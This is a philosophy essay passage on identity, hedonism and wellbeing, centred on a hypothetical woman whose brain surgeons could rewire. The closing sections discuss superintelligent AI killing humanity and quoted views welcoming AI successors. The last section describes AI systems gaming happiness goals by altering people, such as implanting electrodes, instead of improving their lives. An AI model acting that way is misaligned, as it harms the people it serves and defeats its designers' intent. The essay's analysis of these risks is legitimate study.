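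Phillips and other colleagues ran five follow-up studies in 2017. Even academics who study happiness were more reluctant to call a character happy if she lived immorally. Differences in how participants thought she felt did not explain the effect. They could accept that she felt wonderful and still deny that she was happy.

This may have the same source as the effect of direction on identity. Tobia cites work by George Newman and colleagues suggesting that people see a person's good parts as more essential to who that person is, and that this helps explain who they are willing to call happy. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, people also see many non-human things as good at heart, so the habit may reflect a general way of thinking about what things really are.

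A judge who says that Ana's later self "isn't really happy" might therefore mean that it feels nothing pleasant, or that it lives in a way no one should. Only the first meaning is a reason to doubt the rating of 9 as a report of pleasure. The second is an objection to how the later self lives, which a hedonist would say affects its wellbeing only through how it feels.

### Nozick's machine, reversed and replaced

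Nozick set out his experience machine argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with reality.

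He also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, provided that we remained ourselves. This is closer to what the surgeons offer Ana, except that they cannot promise she will remain herself. Her later self will do real things and, if it wants friends, will have real ones. So a reader who would refuse the experience machine because it offers only illusions does not yet have a reason to refuse the rewiring.

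People may also refuse the machine because they like the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by telling undergraduates that they had been put in the machine by mistake and asking whether they wanted to leave. If contact with reality mattered most to them, most would have chosen to leave, whatever their real lives were like. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Even when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half chose to stay.

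These figures suggest that attachment to a familiar life explains part of the reaction to Nozick's case. Bias may not fully explain the reaction, because anyone who leaves the machine also loses everyone they believe they love, and minding that loss can be reasonable.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove this attachment. When he gave students a version of Nozick's original case, 84 per cent refused the machine, and some gave reasons that missed the point, such as the risk that it would break down. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all the stranger's best experiences had been in the machine, and he now had to choose one or the other for good. Opinion was almost evenly divided on what he should do.

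Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that would also provide only pleasant experiences. People were much more willing to take the pill than to plug into the machine, so part of their resistance to the machine seems to be about the tanks and electrodes. They were even more willing to take a pill that improved how well they functioned in the real world.

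These checks support a weaker conclusion than Nozick's, but it is still a problem for hedonists. Even when the students judged a stranger's case and neither life was the starting point, about half did not think the more pleasant life was the right choice. But too many others disagreed for refusing that life to be treated as the obvious answer.

### Precautions for a judge

The experiments suggest several ways to check a verdict on Ana.

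1. **Reverse the change.** Tobia adapts a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised for detecting bias towards the status quo. Suppose a mind like the later self's became one like Ana's overnight. A judge who thinks that mind would survive, but that Ana would not, has to explain the difference. He can also ask whether he would advise it to give up a 9 for a 6. This check is for outsiders. If Ana imagines starting as the later self, she also has to imagine having its values, so a different answer need not reveal any bias.
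2. **Ask who owes the debts.** The judge should ask whether the later self is still married to Ana's husband and bound by her promises, and ask separately how much she has changed. The law might hold the later self to her debts for convenience, so these questions show what someone means by "the same person" more reliably than they show who survives.
3. **Hide the result from whoever decides about survival.** That person needs to know how much of Ana's brain, memory and character remains, but not whether the new character is pleasant or the new life enviable.
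4. **Ask how the state feels before asking whether it is happiness.** If the judge accepts that it feels good but still won't call it happiness, he should say what is missing.
5. **Change the method.** The judge can imagine that a pill or an illness produced the same later self. If his verdict changes, he needs a theory on which the cause matters. Parfit's narrow criterion is one, but simple hedonism is not.
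6. **Imagine a stranger who has lived both ways.** Suppose she has spent half her life with each kind of mind and must now keep one. Neither is then the familiar choice, and the judge can ask which would be better for her without relying on Ana's attachment to the life she already has.

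## What can be good when the result is neither the same person nor happy

Suppose the judge takes all these precautions and still concludes that Ana did not survive the operation and that the later self isn't happy. Suppose also that the later self spends its 40 years cataloguing prime numbers. It meets nearly all its goals but takes no pleasure in doing so, and it rates each year a 9 only because it got what it wanted. Ana has lost the 240 she would have had. Someone might still call the outcome good because the later self is well off without being happy, because the outcome fulfils one of Ana's wishes, because it has value that isn't value for anyone, because the alternative was worse, or because it helps other people.

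### Wellbeing without happiness

Hedonists have to say that the later self gets nothing from its 40 years. They accept the Experience Requirement, which *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2026) defines as the principle that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects their experience. The principle is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person without ever affecting her. But Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and who never finds out or suffers for it. Most people think he is unfortunate. If they are right, things people never feel can be bad for them, and presumably good for them too.

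A desire theorist can therefore credit the later self with the full 360. An objective-list theorist might count its knowledge and achievement as good for it, unless her list includes only goods that the person enjoys or wants. But Nagel's betrayed man can feel, and he would be devastated if he heard of the betrayal. His case suggests that a creature with feelings can have goods and harms it doesn't feel, but it doesn't show that this is possible for a creature without any feelings.

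Peter Singer gives a different reason to doubt the 360. On what he calls the debit view, a new desire is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. Having plenty of water to drink is no reason to make ourselves thirsty. If he is right, when the surgeons gave the later self its love of prime numbers and then let it satisfy that love, they only brought it back to zero.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, replies that if wellbeing consisted in satisfied desires, the debit view would make every life worthless to the person living it. We all begin with no desires. If satisfying each new one only returned us to neutral, nobody could rise above neutral, and everybody's frustrated desires would take them below it. He thinks the view fits desires such as thirst, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, but not what Williams called categorical desires, which give people a reason to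 go on living. The later self's wish to extend its catalogue could be a categorical desire.

His reply seems right, so on a desire theory the later self may really be well off, though Ana gets none of its 360.

### Wishes that come true after the person has gone

Now suppose that Ana began the catalogue herself and always wanted someone to finish it. If the later self finishes it, does that benefit Ana, who no longer exists? Philosophers have discussed this question mainly in the case of the dead. Heathwood imagines Zed, who wants his family to cremate him. If they bury him, they frustrate his desire, and on a standard desire theory this is bad for him. The obvious objection is that Zed no longer exists when they bury him, so the burial can't be bad for him.

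Most defenders answer that the harm falls on Zed while he is alive and has the desire. Critics object that the burial would then have to affect the past. Heathwood thinks this is harmless and compares it to Mia smoking a cigarette and announcing that it is her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette won't have been her last, but nothing will have travelled back in time to change it. Similarly, finishing the catalogue would make it true that Ana, while she lived, was working on something that would succeed.

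Not every fulfilled wish makes a person's life go better. Parfit imagined meeting a gravely ill stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, it is implausible that Parfit's own life has gone better. Defenders therefore count only desires about the person's own life, or aims she has done something to achieve. Ana's catalogue would count as such an aim, but a vague hope that clever minds will exist in the future would not. Mark Overvold went further and counted only desires whose fulfillment requires the person to exist at the time, which excludes everything after Ana's operation.

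The later self may also have no interest in what Ana wanted, but Ana, like Rupina, never changed her mind. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, finds it plausible that desires stop counting if the person abandons them, but not if she loses them through death or sudden cognitive impairment.

Heathwood doubts that the distinction is enough. Richard Brandt described his six-year-old son, who wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned 50. If the son no longer wanted to by then, we would ignore the childhood wish, even if he had lost it through a blow to the head. But we would then have the 50-year-old's tastes to consider. If Ana no longer exists, she has no later tastes that could replace her wish, so the example is a better objection in cases where the person survives.

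It is harder to say how much such a benefit could be worth. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) imagines Rosa, who dies contented at 100 with one weak wish left, that people will only ever speak well of her. A cult then forms that believes she was the Antichrist, and its members slander her every day for thousands of years. If each slander harms her slightly, the harms will eventually outweigh all the good in her life, and her life will not have been worth living. Kultgen finds this unbelievable and concludes that nobody can be harmed after death.

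The same calculation gives absurd results for benefits. If each day of work on the catalogue were worth 0.001 to Ana, the later self could make up for her loss of 240 by working for about 660 years. Defenders can avoid this by saying that a desire is satisfied only once, or that the benefits are limited. But then the finished catalogue can make up for Ana's loss only if it mattered to her about as much as the rest of her life put together. Kultgen also mentions Ben Bramble's argument that Van Gogh's enormous fame after his death did not make his life any less unfortunate. Christopher Fruge disagrees with both and argues that people can have wellbeing even after they die. On his view, defenders would still have to show that a fulfilled wish was worth as much to Ana as 40 good years.

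### Beauty that nobody sees

Perhaps the outcome is good although it is good for no one. Henry Sidgwick thought this was impossible. He wrote that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if there were no chance that human beings would contemplate it. G. E. Moore replied in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see. One is as beautiful as they can imagine, with mountains, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is the ugliest they can imagine, a single heap of filth. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it if we could do nothing better.

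If Moore was right, the catalogue's elegance might give it value even if nobody, including the later self, ever appreciated it. But readers can compare Moore's two worlds only by picturing them, which adds the spectator he told them to leave out. They may prefer the beautiful world because they imagine looking at it.

Moore himself also largely conceded the point in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, where he agreed with Sidgwick that unseen beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. He thought the greatest goods by far were personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things. Ana's old life, with its friends and concerts, was full of both, and the later self's life has neither, so by Moore's standard the exchange is a great loss.

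Other philosophers reject value of this kind because they think whatever is good must be good for someone. Chappell defends a version of this view, which he calls welfarism, in *Value Receptacles*. He holds that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. He contrasts this with Utility Fundamentalism, on which pleasure is simply good and people matter only as places where it can occur. If a welfarist became convinced that some pain was good for Bob in itself, she would no longer want to relieve it for its own sake, whereas a Utility Fundamentalist would want to remove it whether or not this helped Bob.

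A follower of Moore can reply that welfarists assume what they need to prove, since his two worlds are meant to be a counterexample. So argument alone probably can't settle the dispute. But the dispute makes little difference here, because even on Moore's view unseen beauty could only break a tie between outcomes that were otherwise equally good, and Ana's 240 means these are not equally good.

### Ending agony and helping others

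So far Ana has had a good life to lose. Suppose instead that she has an incurable illness and can expect 40 years at −3 a year, or −120 in all. Fred Feldman proposed that an event is bad for someone if her life would have been better without it. By the same reasoning, an operation that ended Ana's existence would be better for her by 120 than living on, even though nothing good would follow. Chappell likewise allows that death can be wholly good for someone, since he thinks part of its badness lies in the plans and projects it cuts short.

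This is the only one of the five reasons that can easily make the outcome better for Ana herself. But a painless death would have spared her just as much, so the later self adds nothing to the benefit. A treatment that removed the pain and left her alive, as Mayberg's stimulation did for some depressed patients, would be better than either death or replacement. "Not happy" can also mean feeling nothing or being miserable. The argument requires that the later self not be in agony, because replacing Ana with another sufferer would prevent no suffering.

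Benefits to other people are easier to accept as good, but we learn less about Ana from them. The later self might help engineers with its catalogue, or save thousands of lives through work in another field. But when a man dies and his heart saves a stranger, we don't conclude that dying was good for him. Other people would also have gained just as much if the surgeons had operated on Ana by force. If she had wanted to help in this way, the benefits would also fulfil one of her aims, and would count for her as much or as little as the finished catalogue does.

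### Death and replacement

For Ana, then, the outcome is close to a painless death after which someone builds another being. It differs in that the later self inherits her body and perhaps her memories, and Parfit would say that such ties can preserve some of what matters in survival. But these ties would give her a stake in the later self's happiness, and the later self has no happiness, so she gains nothing from them, however strong her time-relative interest might have been.

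Whether the world as a whole is better is a separate question. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The table shows how the exchange counts on each view, assuming that Ana's old life is worth 240 whether we measure pleasure or satisfied desires.

| View | Ana | Later self | Result |
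|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, counting pleasure | −240 | 0 | Loss of 240 |
| Total view, counting satisfied desires | −240 | +360 | Gain of 120 |
| Person-affecting view, on which existing can't benefit anyone | −240 | Not counted | Loss of 240 |
| Person-affecting view, on which existing can be a benefit, counting satisfied desires | −240 | +360 | Gain of 120 |

The two kinds of view therefore disagree only if coming into existence can't be a benefit. In *Persson's merely possible persons*, Bykvist and a colleague explain that if it can be better for a person to exist than not to exist, it is easy to see why creating an ecstatic person makes the world better. But this seems to require that a world can be worse for someone who never exists in it. Ingmar Persson accepted this and held that merely possible people are worse off for not existing. Bykvist and his colleague argue that Persson's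 case for this claim fails.

If they are right, then on a person-affecting view the 360 is no reason to replace Ana. But the same reasoning seems to exclude any misery the later self would feel. A person-affecting theorist who wants to count the misery but not the satisfaction has to explain the asymmetry that troubled McKerlie.

The total view faces the opposite problem. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* describes the common complaint that this view treats people as replaceable containers of utility that don't matter in their own right. Singer thought animals with no awareness of themselves could be replaced, so killing one painlessly could be permissible if another, equally well-off animal took its place. He denied that persons could be replaced, because they want to go on living and a new life can't make up for frustrating that desire.

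The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh Ana's desire to live, new preferences created to replace it couldn't outweigh it too. Singer answered with the debit view, on which creating and satisfying a new preference adds nothing. McMahan argues that this answer puts Singer in a dilemma. Everyone has some frustrated desires, so on the debit view it would be wrong to have children unless other goods in their lives, such as pleasure and love, could outweigh the frustration. Singer said that they could, but then enough of those goods in a replacement's life could also outweigh Ana's desire to live. If Singer instead gives desires absolute priority over those goods, they can't justify replacing Ana, but it would also be wrong for anyone to have children. McMahan still believes that persons are irreplaceable, though on different grounds.

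Chappell thinks utilitarians can answer the charge by improving their theory of value. They could say that death is bad both because it prevents future happiness and because it thwarts the person's plans. A slightly happier substitute would then be no improvement. In Ana's case, this makes a difference only if the harm of thwarting her plans outweighs the gain of 120. A large enough gain would always justify replacing her.

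Chappell's other answer is about the attitude of the person choosing. Connie has enough antidote to save one of two poison victims. If she is as indifferent between them as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens, she has made a moral mistake. Chappell says she should feel torn, because each victim matters separately, and he argues that a utilitarian can agree. This is a good reply to the complaint that utilitarians don't value individuals, but it gives Ana very little protection. A utilitarian surgeon could feel torn about her, regret her loss and still replace her to reach a higher total of wellbeing.

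Simon Knutsson extends the charge to everyone at once. In one case, someone can kill all the people on Earth and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Knutsson aims to show that traditional utilitarians cannot consistently dismiss negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, on the ground that it would require destroying the world.

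G. A. Cohen's view would give a more direct reason to protect Ana. He held that we have reason to cherish the good things that already exist, and not just to produce as much good as possible. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a critical essay, illustrates the idea with a button that would replace your children with slightly better ones. Most parents wouldn't press it, and they wouldn't think refusing was a mistake. Cohen's view explains why Ana's life has a claim that the later self's life didn't have before it existed. It doesn't specify how much better a replacement would have to be to outweigh that claim.

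### Bliss without a self

Some utilitarians have imagined turning matter and energy into "utilitronium", which would be arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, with no thoughts, memories or projects. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, asks why the idea appeals to almost no one. One reason he gives is that people expect they would no longer be themselves. If someone converted Ana's body into utilitronium, it seems the bliss wouldn't be hers.

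Pearce contrasts this with raising a person's hedonic set-point, the level her mood tends to return to. If Ana's days now range from 4 to 8, they might then range from 7 to 11. She would still prefer some days to others, for much the same reasons as before, and she would seem to keep most of her values, memories and preferences. Pearce leaves open whether she would really be the same person and whether that matters. But he thinks only this kind of bliss is compatible with intelligence. His reason is that an intelligent creature has to respond differently to good and bad news, which something uniformly rewarded can't do.

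He also challenges the reluctance to give up the self. People lose their sense of self during an orgasm and rarely complain that it lasts too long, so he asks why anyone would want a far greater ecstasy to end. The comparison is weak because enjoying a brief loss of self doesn't mean agreeing to a permanent one. After an orgasm, people regain their sense of self. They can remember the experience and be glad of it, and it is part of a life that contains much else.

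Utilitarians disagree about whether utilitronium is worth anything. A Utility Fundamentalist thinks it is the best thing there could be. A welfarist such as Chappell thinks its pleasure is good only if there is someone for whom it is good. A hedonist can reply that any felt pleasure must have a subject, however simple, and a theorist who thinks we are minds might agree that bare experience is enough for there to be one. The pleasure would then be good for a being with no past, no plans and no wish to continue, the sort of being that Singer thought replaceable.

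Moore would have valued utilitronium very little. He thought the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony produces could hardly have any great value by itself, if nobody was conscious of the notes. Utilitronium would be like that emotion without the music. In any case, Ana should prefer the higher set-point. It would satisfy most of her reasons to want more pleasure, and she would probably still be there to feel it.

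### Successors unlike us

The same questions arise about the human species. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement, *Losing the Future*, describes what they fear would happen next. Machines would harvest the energy of every star within thousands of light years, and there would be nobody to feel happy about it. They think consciousness is probably unnecessary for efficient thought. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. They stress that this is a guess, but put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well below 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still.

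They also wouldn't be satisfied with pleasure alone. If an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that could feel maximum pleasure, they would consider it a tragedy compared with the future we could have had. They want there to be people who care about one another and lead full lives, whether those people have two eyes or five.

In a companion piece, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, Soares imagines an AI that destroys humanity and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the shows are very complex, but nothing conscious remains to watch them. This is close to Moore's unseen world, and Soares thinks it is desolate. A follower of Moore could find slight value in the shows if they were beautiful, but their complexity alone wouldn't make them so.

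Others are more willing to see humans replaced. The same piece quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". According to the *New York Times*, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, saying they care about minds of every kind and hope humanity will one day build some that surpass it. But they deny that intelligent successors would automatically be conscious or flourishing, and they think killing people to make room for them would be monstrous in any case. An answer to Sutton should include both points, since someone can accept that humans won't last for ever and still object to being killed.

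In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept successors unlike humans if they were conscious, were distinct individuals and cared about things such as art and philosophy, even if he couldn't understand their art. He doubts that merging with AI will save humans from being replaced, because it would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. People who merged with AI might therefore end up in Ana's position.

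Even if the successors had all these qualities, Alexander would object to their taking over by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes, and more advanced than we are, but he thinks we would be justified in fighting them because they have no right to our lives. Ana could make the same objection to surgeons who operated on her without asking, however admirable the later self might be. If she had agreed, that objection would no longer apply, but she would still have lost her 240.

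## Reaching a verdict when the answers are uncertain

Ana has to choose without knowing whether she would survive or whether the later self would really be well off. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge puts the chance that she survives as the same individual at 80 per cent and, independently, the chance that the new state is real wellbeing, worth the full 360, at 70 per cent. The uncertainty in the first figure comes mostly from doubt about which theory of identity is true, so no brain scan could change it. Evidence about the operation could change the second.

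| Outcome | Chance | Value for Ana | Value for whoever is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana survives and is well off | 56% | 360 | 360 |
| Ana survives but is not well off | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else is there and is well off | 14% | 0 | 360 |
| Someone else is there and is not well off | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 201.6 | 252 |

If only Ana's good counts, the rewiring is worth 0.56 × 360 = 201.6. That is less than the 240 she already expects, so she should refuse. If the new being's wellbeing also counts when Ana is gone, the rewiring is worth 252 and she should accept. (Neither sum should subtract 240 for her death, because the comparison with refusing already includes that loss.)

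The whole difference comes from the 14 per cent chance that someone else is well off. The last column measures impersonal good rather than what is good for Ana, so her survival makes no difference there, and 0.7 × 360 is 252 whether she is certain to live or certain to die. A judge who gives some weight to a stranger's wellbeing would have to count it at about 76 per cent of Ana's own before the verdict changed.

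The calculation for Ana also depends on the two doubts being independent, and they may not be. A deeper rewiring probably makes both survival and recognisable happiness less likely. If Ana survived in every case in which the new state was real wellbeing, the chance of both would be 70 per cent, and the rewiring would be worth 252 to her. If survival and real wellbeing coincided as rarely as possible, the chance would be 50 per cent and the value 180. She gains only if the chance of both is above two-thirds.

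Zero may also be the wrong value for the outcomes that go badly. Suppose the state that passes for happiness is really misery, at −3 a year or −120 in all. The value for Ana falls to 172.8 and the value for whoever is there falls to 216, both below the 240 for refusing. Even at −1 a year, the second sum falls to 240, so anyone who accepts because of the 252 is assuming that a failed rewiring would be almost painless. But if Ana survived without happiness and still had knowledge or friendship worth 4 a year, the first sum would rise to exactly 240.

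### A chance of surviving and the strength of ties

If Ana has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, she may be dead by morning. If she is instead sure to survive but with ties of 0.8, her stake in the later years is four-fifths of what it would otherwise be. With McMahan's multiplier at 0.8, the rewiring is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 360, which is again 201.6. Although the two cases have the same value, Ana could still reasonably mind the risk of death more than the weaker ties.

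A judge can use both the probability of survival and the multiplier if they express different doubts. He might be 80 per cent confident in the theories on which Ana survives, and also think that losing her values would weaken her stake even if she survives. The rewiring is then worth about 161 to her, and he should also discount the 240 for the ordinary drift of 40 years. But if he puts her survival at 80 per cent because her values would change so much, and then sets the multiplier at 0.8 for the same reason, he is counting the same loss twice.

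He can check by asking what would change each number. A proof that Ana is an animal would raise her chance of survival to 100 per cent but leave her ties to the later self as weak as before. A follower of Parfit, who thinks the ties are what matters, should use only the multiplier. If Ana's case were like the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, where he thought the question of survival was empty, the 80 per cent would not refer to any hidden fact about whether she survives.

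### What Ana cannot know beforehand

All these calculations need a value for the new life, and L. A. Paul denies that someone in Ana's position could rationally assign one. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which is both for most people.

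Paul borrows a character from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Before she leaves, she can't know what seeing red is like. Paul concludes that Mary also can't know whether it will delight or terrify her, or how strongly, so she can't assign the experience a value to use in a calculation. More cautious rules don't help. Maximin, for example, recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but Mary would need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

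Paul also considers relying on other people's results. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one because statistics indicate that she will be better off without. Anne expects to be miserable as a parent, but she has a child because statistics indicate that she will be better off with one. Paul finds both decisions bizarre, since each woman has to ignore her own sense of what being a parent would be like.

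Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, see nothing bizarre in Anne's choice. She has learned something about what would satisfy her preferences, and imagination is not the only way to learn that. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. If a funfair's Mystery Closet offers a very rare experience, and all of its thousands of visitors say they greatly valued it, Mary can sensibly go in. If half the people who eat durian like it and the other half feel slightly sick, she can give herself an even chance of each. She can also learn from behaviour, since anyone can see that a dog racing about on a beach is having a good time. Similar experiences help too. Someone who hates anchovies and hears that Vegemite is intensely salty has reason to expect to dislike it.

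They also think Paul's examples mix ignorance of what a particular experience is like with ignorance of which of several experiences one will have. Decision theory was designed for the second kind.

Their reply seems right about parenthood, but it helps Ana less. There may be no earlier patients to ask, and if there are, the surgeons chose the values by which those patients rate their lives. Behaviour is a poor guide to a mind that may not show pleasure as humans and dogs do, and by stipulation Ana has felt nothing very similar. Dougherty and colleagues accept that sparse or conflicting evidence and changing preferences can make such decisions hard, but they deny that the novelty of the experience causes the difficulty. Even good statistics might not apply to Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's argument that someone must first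 rule out belonging to a group that fares differently. If 70 per cent of rewired people did well, Ana could not claim a 70 per cent chance for herself until she had ruled this out.

So the judge should treat the 70 per cent as a rough guess and check how far it can move before the verdict changes. With survival at 80 per cent, the sum for Ana favours refusing unless the chance of real wellbeing is above 83 per cent. The sum that counts anyone's wellbeing favours accepting only if that chance is above 67 per cent, just below the guess. Ana's ignorance therefore weakens the argument for accepting much more than the argument for refusing.

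Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of "revelation". Ana would ask whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she would become, rather than whether it would be pleasant. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out a person's practical identity, the values, commitments and social roles that she endorses. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it would be like, but she knows that she values helping people in need, and that is a reason to go however it feels. Her values may change once she is there, but the paper replies that this matters much less to someone who wants her actions to express what she cares about now than to someone who is choosing between future experiences. When her values support both options, revelation can break the tie.

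This gives Ana a way to decide with integrity, but she still won't know whether the result would be good for her. It will also usually lead her to refuse. Julia's values give her a reason to go to Syria, but few people have values that give them a reason to replace those values. Ana might be an exception if she had spent her life trying to understand other kinds of mind.

### Small steps and Gandhi's pills

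Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought people could not make such decisions rationally but could still make them reasonably, by easing into the change and keeping a way out, as when a couple lives together before marrying. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences already build up gradually over long periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, which can begin with a smile and a coffee and end in a life neither person could have imagined.

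If Ana were rewired in small steps and agreed to each one, Paul's problem would be less severe, because each step would give her some idea of the next. But by the time she knew what the last step was like, she would no longer have the values she started with. Scott Alexander gives an example of why this matters in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012).

Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a different pill, which would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. With 99 per cent of his old reluctance, he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

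Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95 per cent and no further. After five pills he has $5 million and has reached his limit, but the 95 per cent Gandhi now has to refuse the sixth pill. He cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90 per cent, and once there he would be comfortable at 85. If every Gandhi will tolerate a drop of five points, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi. Each pill was acceptable to the man who took it, yet the result is what the original Gandhi refused $1 million to avoid.

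Each Gandhi's choice looks sensible if he considers only the next few pills. But later Gandhis accept changes that the original would not, as when the 95 per cent Gandhi agrees to become the 90 per cent one. If the original can foresee this, he should weigh all the pills that will follow when deciding whether to take the first. He could refuse to start, but Alexander finds that odd too, since Gandhi would be turning down $1 million to avoid a change that might hardly affect how he acts.

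Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary stopping point that becomes special because the person commits to it in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The 95 per cent Gandhi would love to move the fence to 90, so the fence will hold only if he would lose something he still cares about by crossing it.

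Ana would need such a fence if the surgeons offered her the series of ten operations described earlier. From her standpoint before the first operation, it would be best to stop after the third. Her position is worse than Gandhi's because his pills weaken only his reluctance to kill, so his oath still binds him, while her operations change her core values, which may include her respect for promises. Someone whose mind the surgeons have not altered should therefore hold her to the limit.

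Not every gradual change is a trap. Agnes Callard describes people who aspire to values they only dimly grasp so far, like a beginner who wants to learn to appreciate wine. Unlike Gandhi, who takes each pill for the money, the beginner takes each step because of where it leads. If Ana wants to become something like the later self, reaching the end of the series fulfils her plan, but if she accepts each operation only for the extra wellbeing, she is in Gandhi's position.

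### What each rule costs

Under the calculations above, Ana should choose the option with the highest expected value. The opposite approach is to refuse any change that might be fatal. Nicholas Agar has argued that uploading one's mind to a computer would be irrational if there were any chance that it meant death. Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that this principle can't guide anyone, because too many actions carry some chance of death. Levy is right about the principle, since it would forbid crossing a road. But Ana's 20 per cent risk is very large, and an expected-value calculation can give it great weight while still allowing risks as small as crossing a road.

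Maximising expected value has its own drawback, because a big enough promise can outweigh almost any doubt. If the surgeons promised 3,600 instead of 360, Ana should by this rule accept even with a 7 per cent chance of surviving and being well off. Rebecca Chan raises a related objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to try to believe in God. She argues that faith would change the unbeliever into someone else, in the sense that matters for self-interest, so the happiness would not benefit the person making the bet. In Ana's case, if the ties are close to zero, multiplying the prize by ten does very little for her. Maximising expected value also doesn't take consent into account. If the surgeons count wellbeing regardless of whose it is, 252 is more than 240 whether or not Ana agrees.

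Requiring consent would prevent forced operations. It would also stop doctors from helping people who refuse a treatment that would be good for them, as Sharon refuses her medication. And if the rule requires consent only at each step, Gandhi's pills satisfy it. The rule could instead require the original Ana to approve the final state. That would prevent drift, but she would have to approve something she can't imagine, and she would have a veto over everything her later selves might learn.

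Reversibility can be worth a great deal. Suppose Ana could live as the later self for a trial period, after which the surgeons would restore her, and the trial would show for certain whether the new state was real wellbeing. If it was (a 70 per cent chance), she would go back to it permanently, for an expected 0.8 × 360 = 288. If it wasn't, she would keep her 240. The trial is therefore worth 0.7 × 288 + 0.3 × 240 = 273.6, compared with 201.6 for the irreversible operation. That is 33.6 more than refusing, or more than five years of her present life, although the trial would not show whether she would survive a permanent change.

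That figure is optimistic. A restored human brain might not remember a non-human feeling well enough to judge it. The later self might also refuse to go back, so the return has to happen automatically on a date Ana fixes in advance. If the rule *required* reversibility, it would forbid some operations that are clearly worth the risk. If Ana had an incurable illness that made her remaining life worth −120, she would do far better to take an irreversible rewiring worth 201.6.

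A fixed stopping point is the best protection against drift, but it also stops people who have learned something new. After the third operation, Ana might have a good reason to continue, and the friend guarding the limit would still have to stop her. She could let the friend make exceptions, but her later self might be very persuasive. The limit is easiest to justify when the next step is irreversible, because stopping too early would only delay her, while if she went too far she would permanently lose what she was trying to protect.

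## What an AI system should count as a person's welfare when it can change that person

So far the surgeons and the judge of Ana's case have been different people. An AI system able to rewire her could do both jobs. If its designers reward it for making her happy or for satisfying her preferences, it can score well either by improving her life or by changing her so that she is content with the life she already has. The second method may be much easier.

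### Early warnings

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed training machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness their goal. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers never intended. A system meant to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent grins, or, if meant to make them happy, implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

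Molecular smiley faces aren't happy, so that machine has missed its target. People with electrodes might feel wonderful, and a simple hedonist would have trouble saying what had gone wrong. Ana's case is harder still for a designer, because her later self would be satisfied by its own standards and could explain why.

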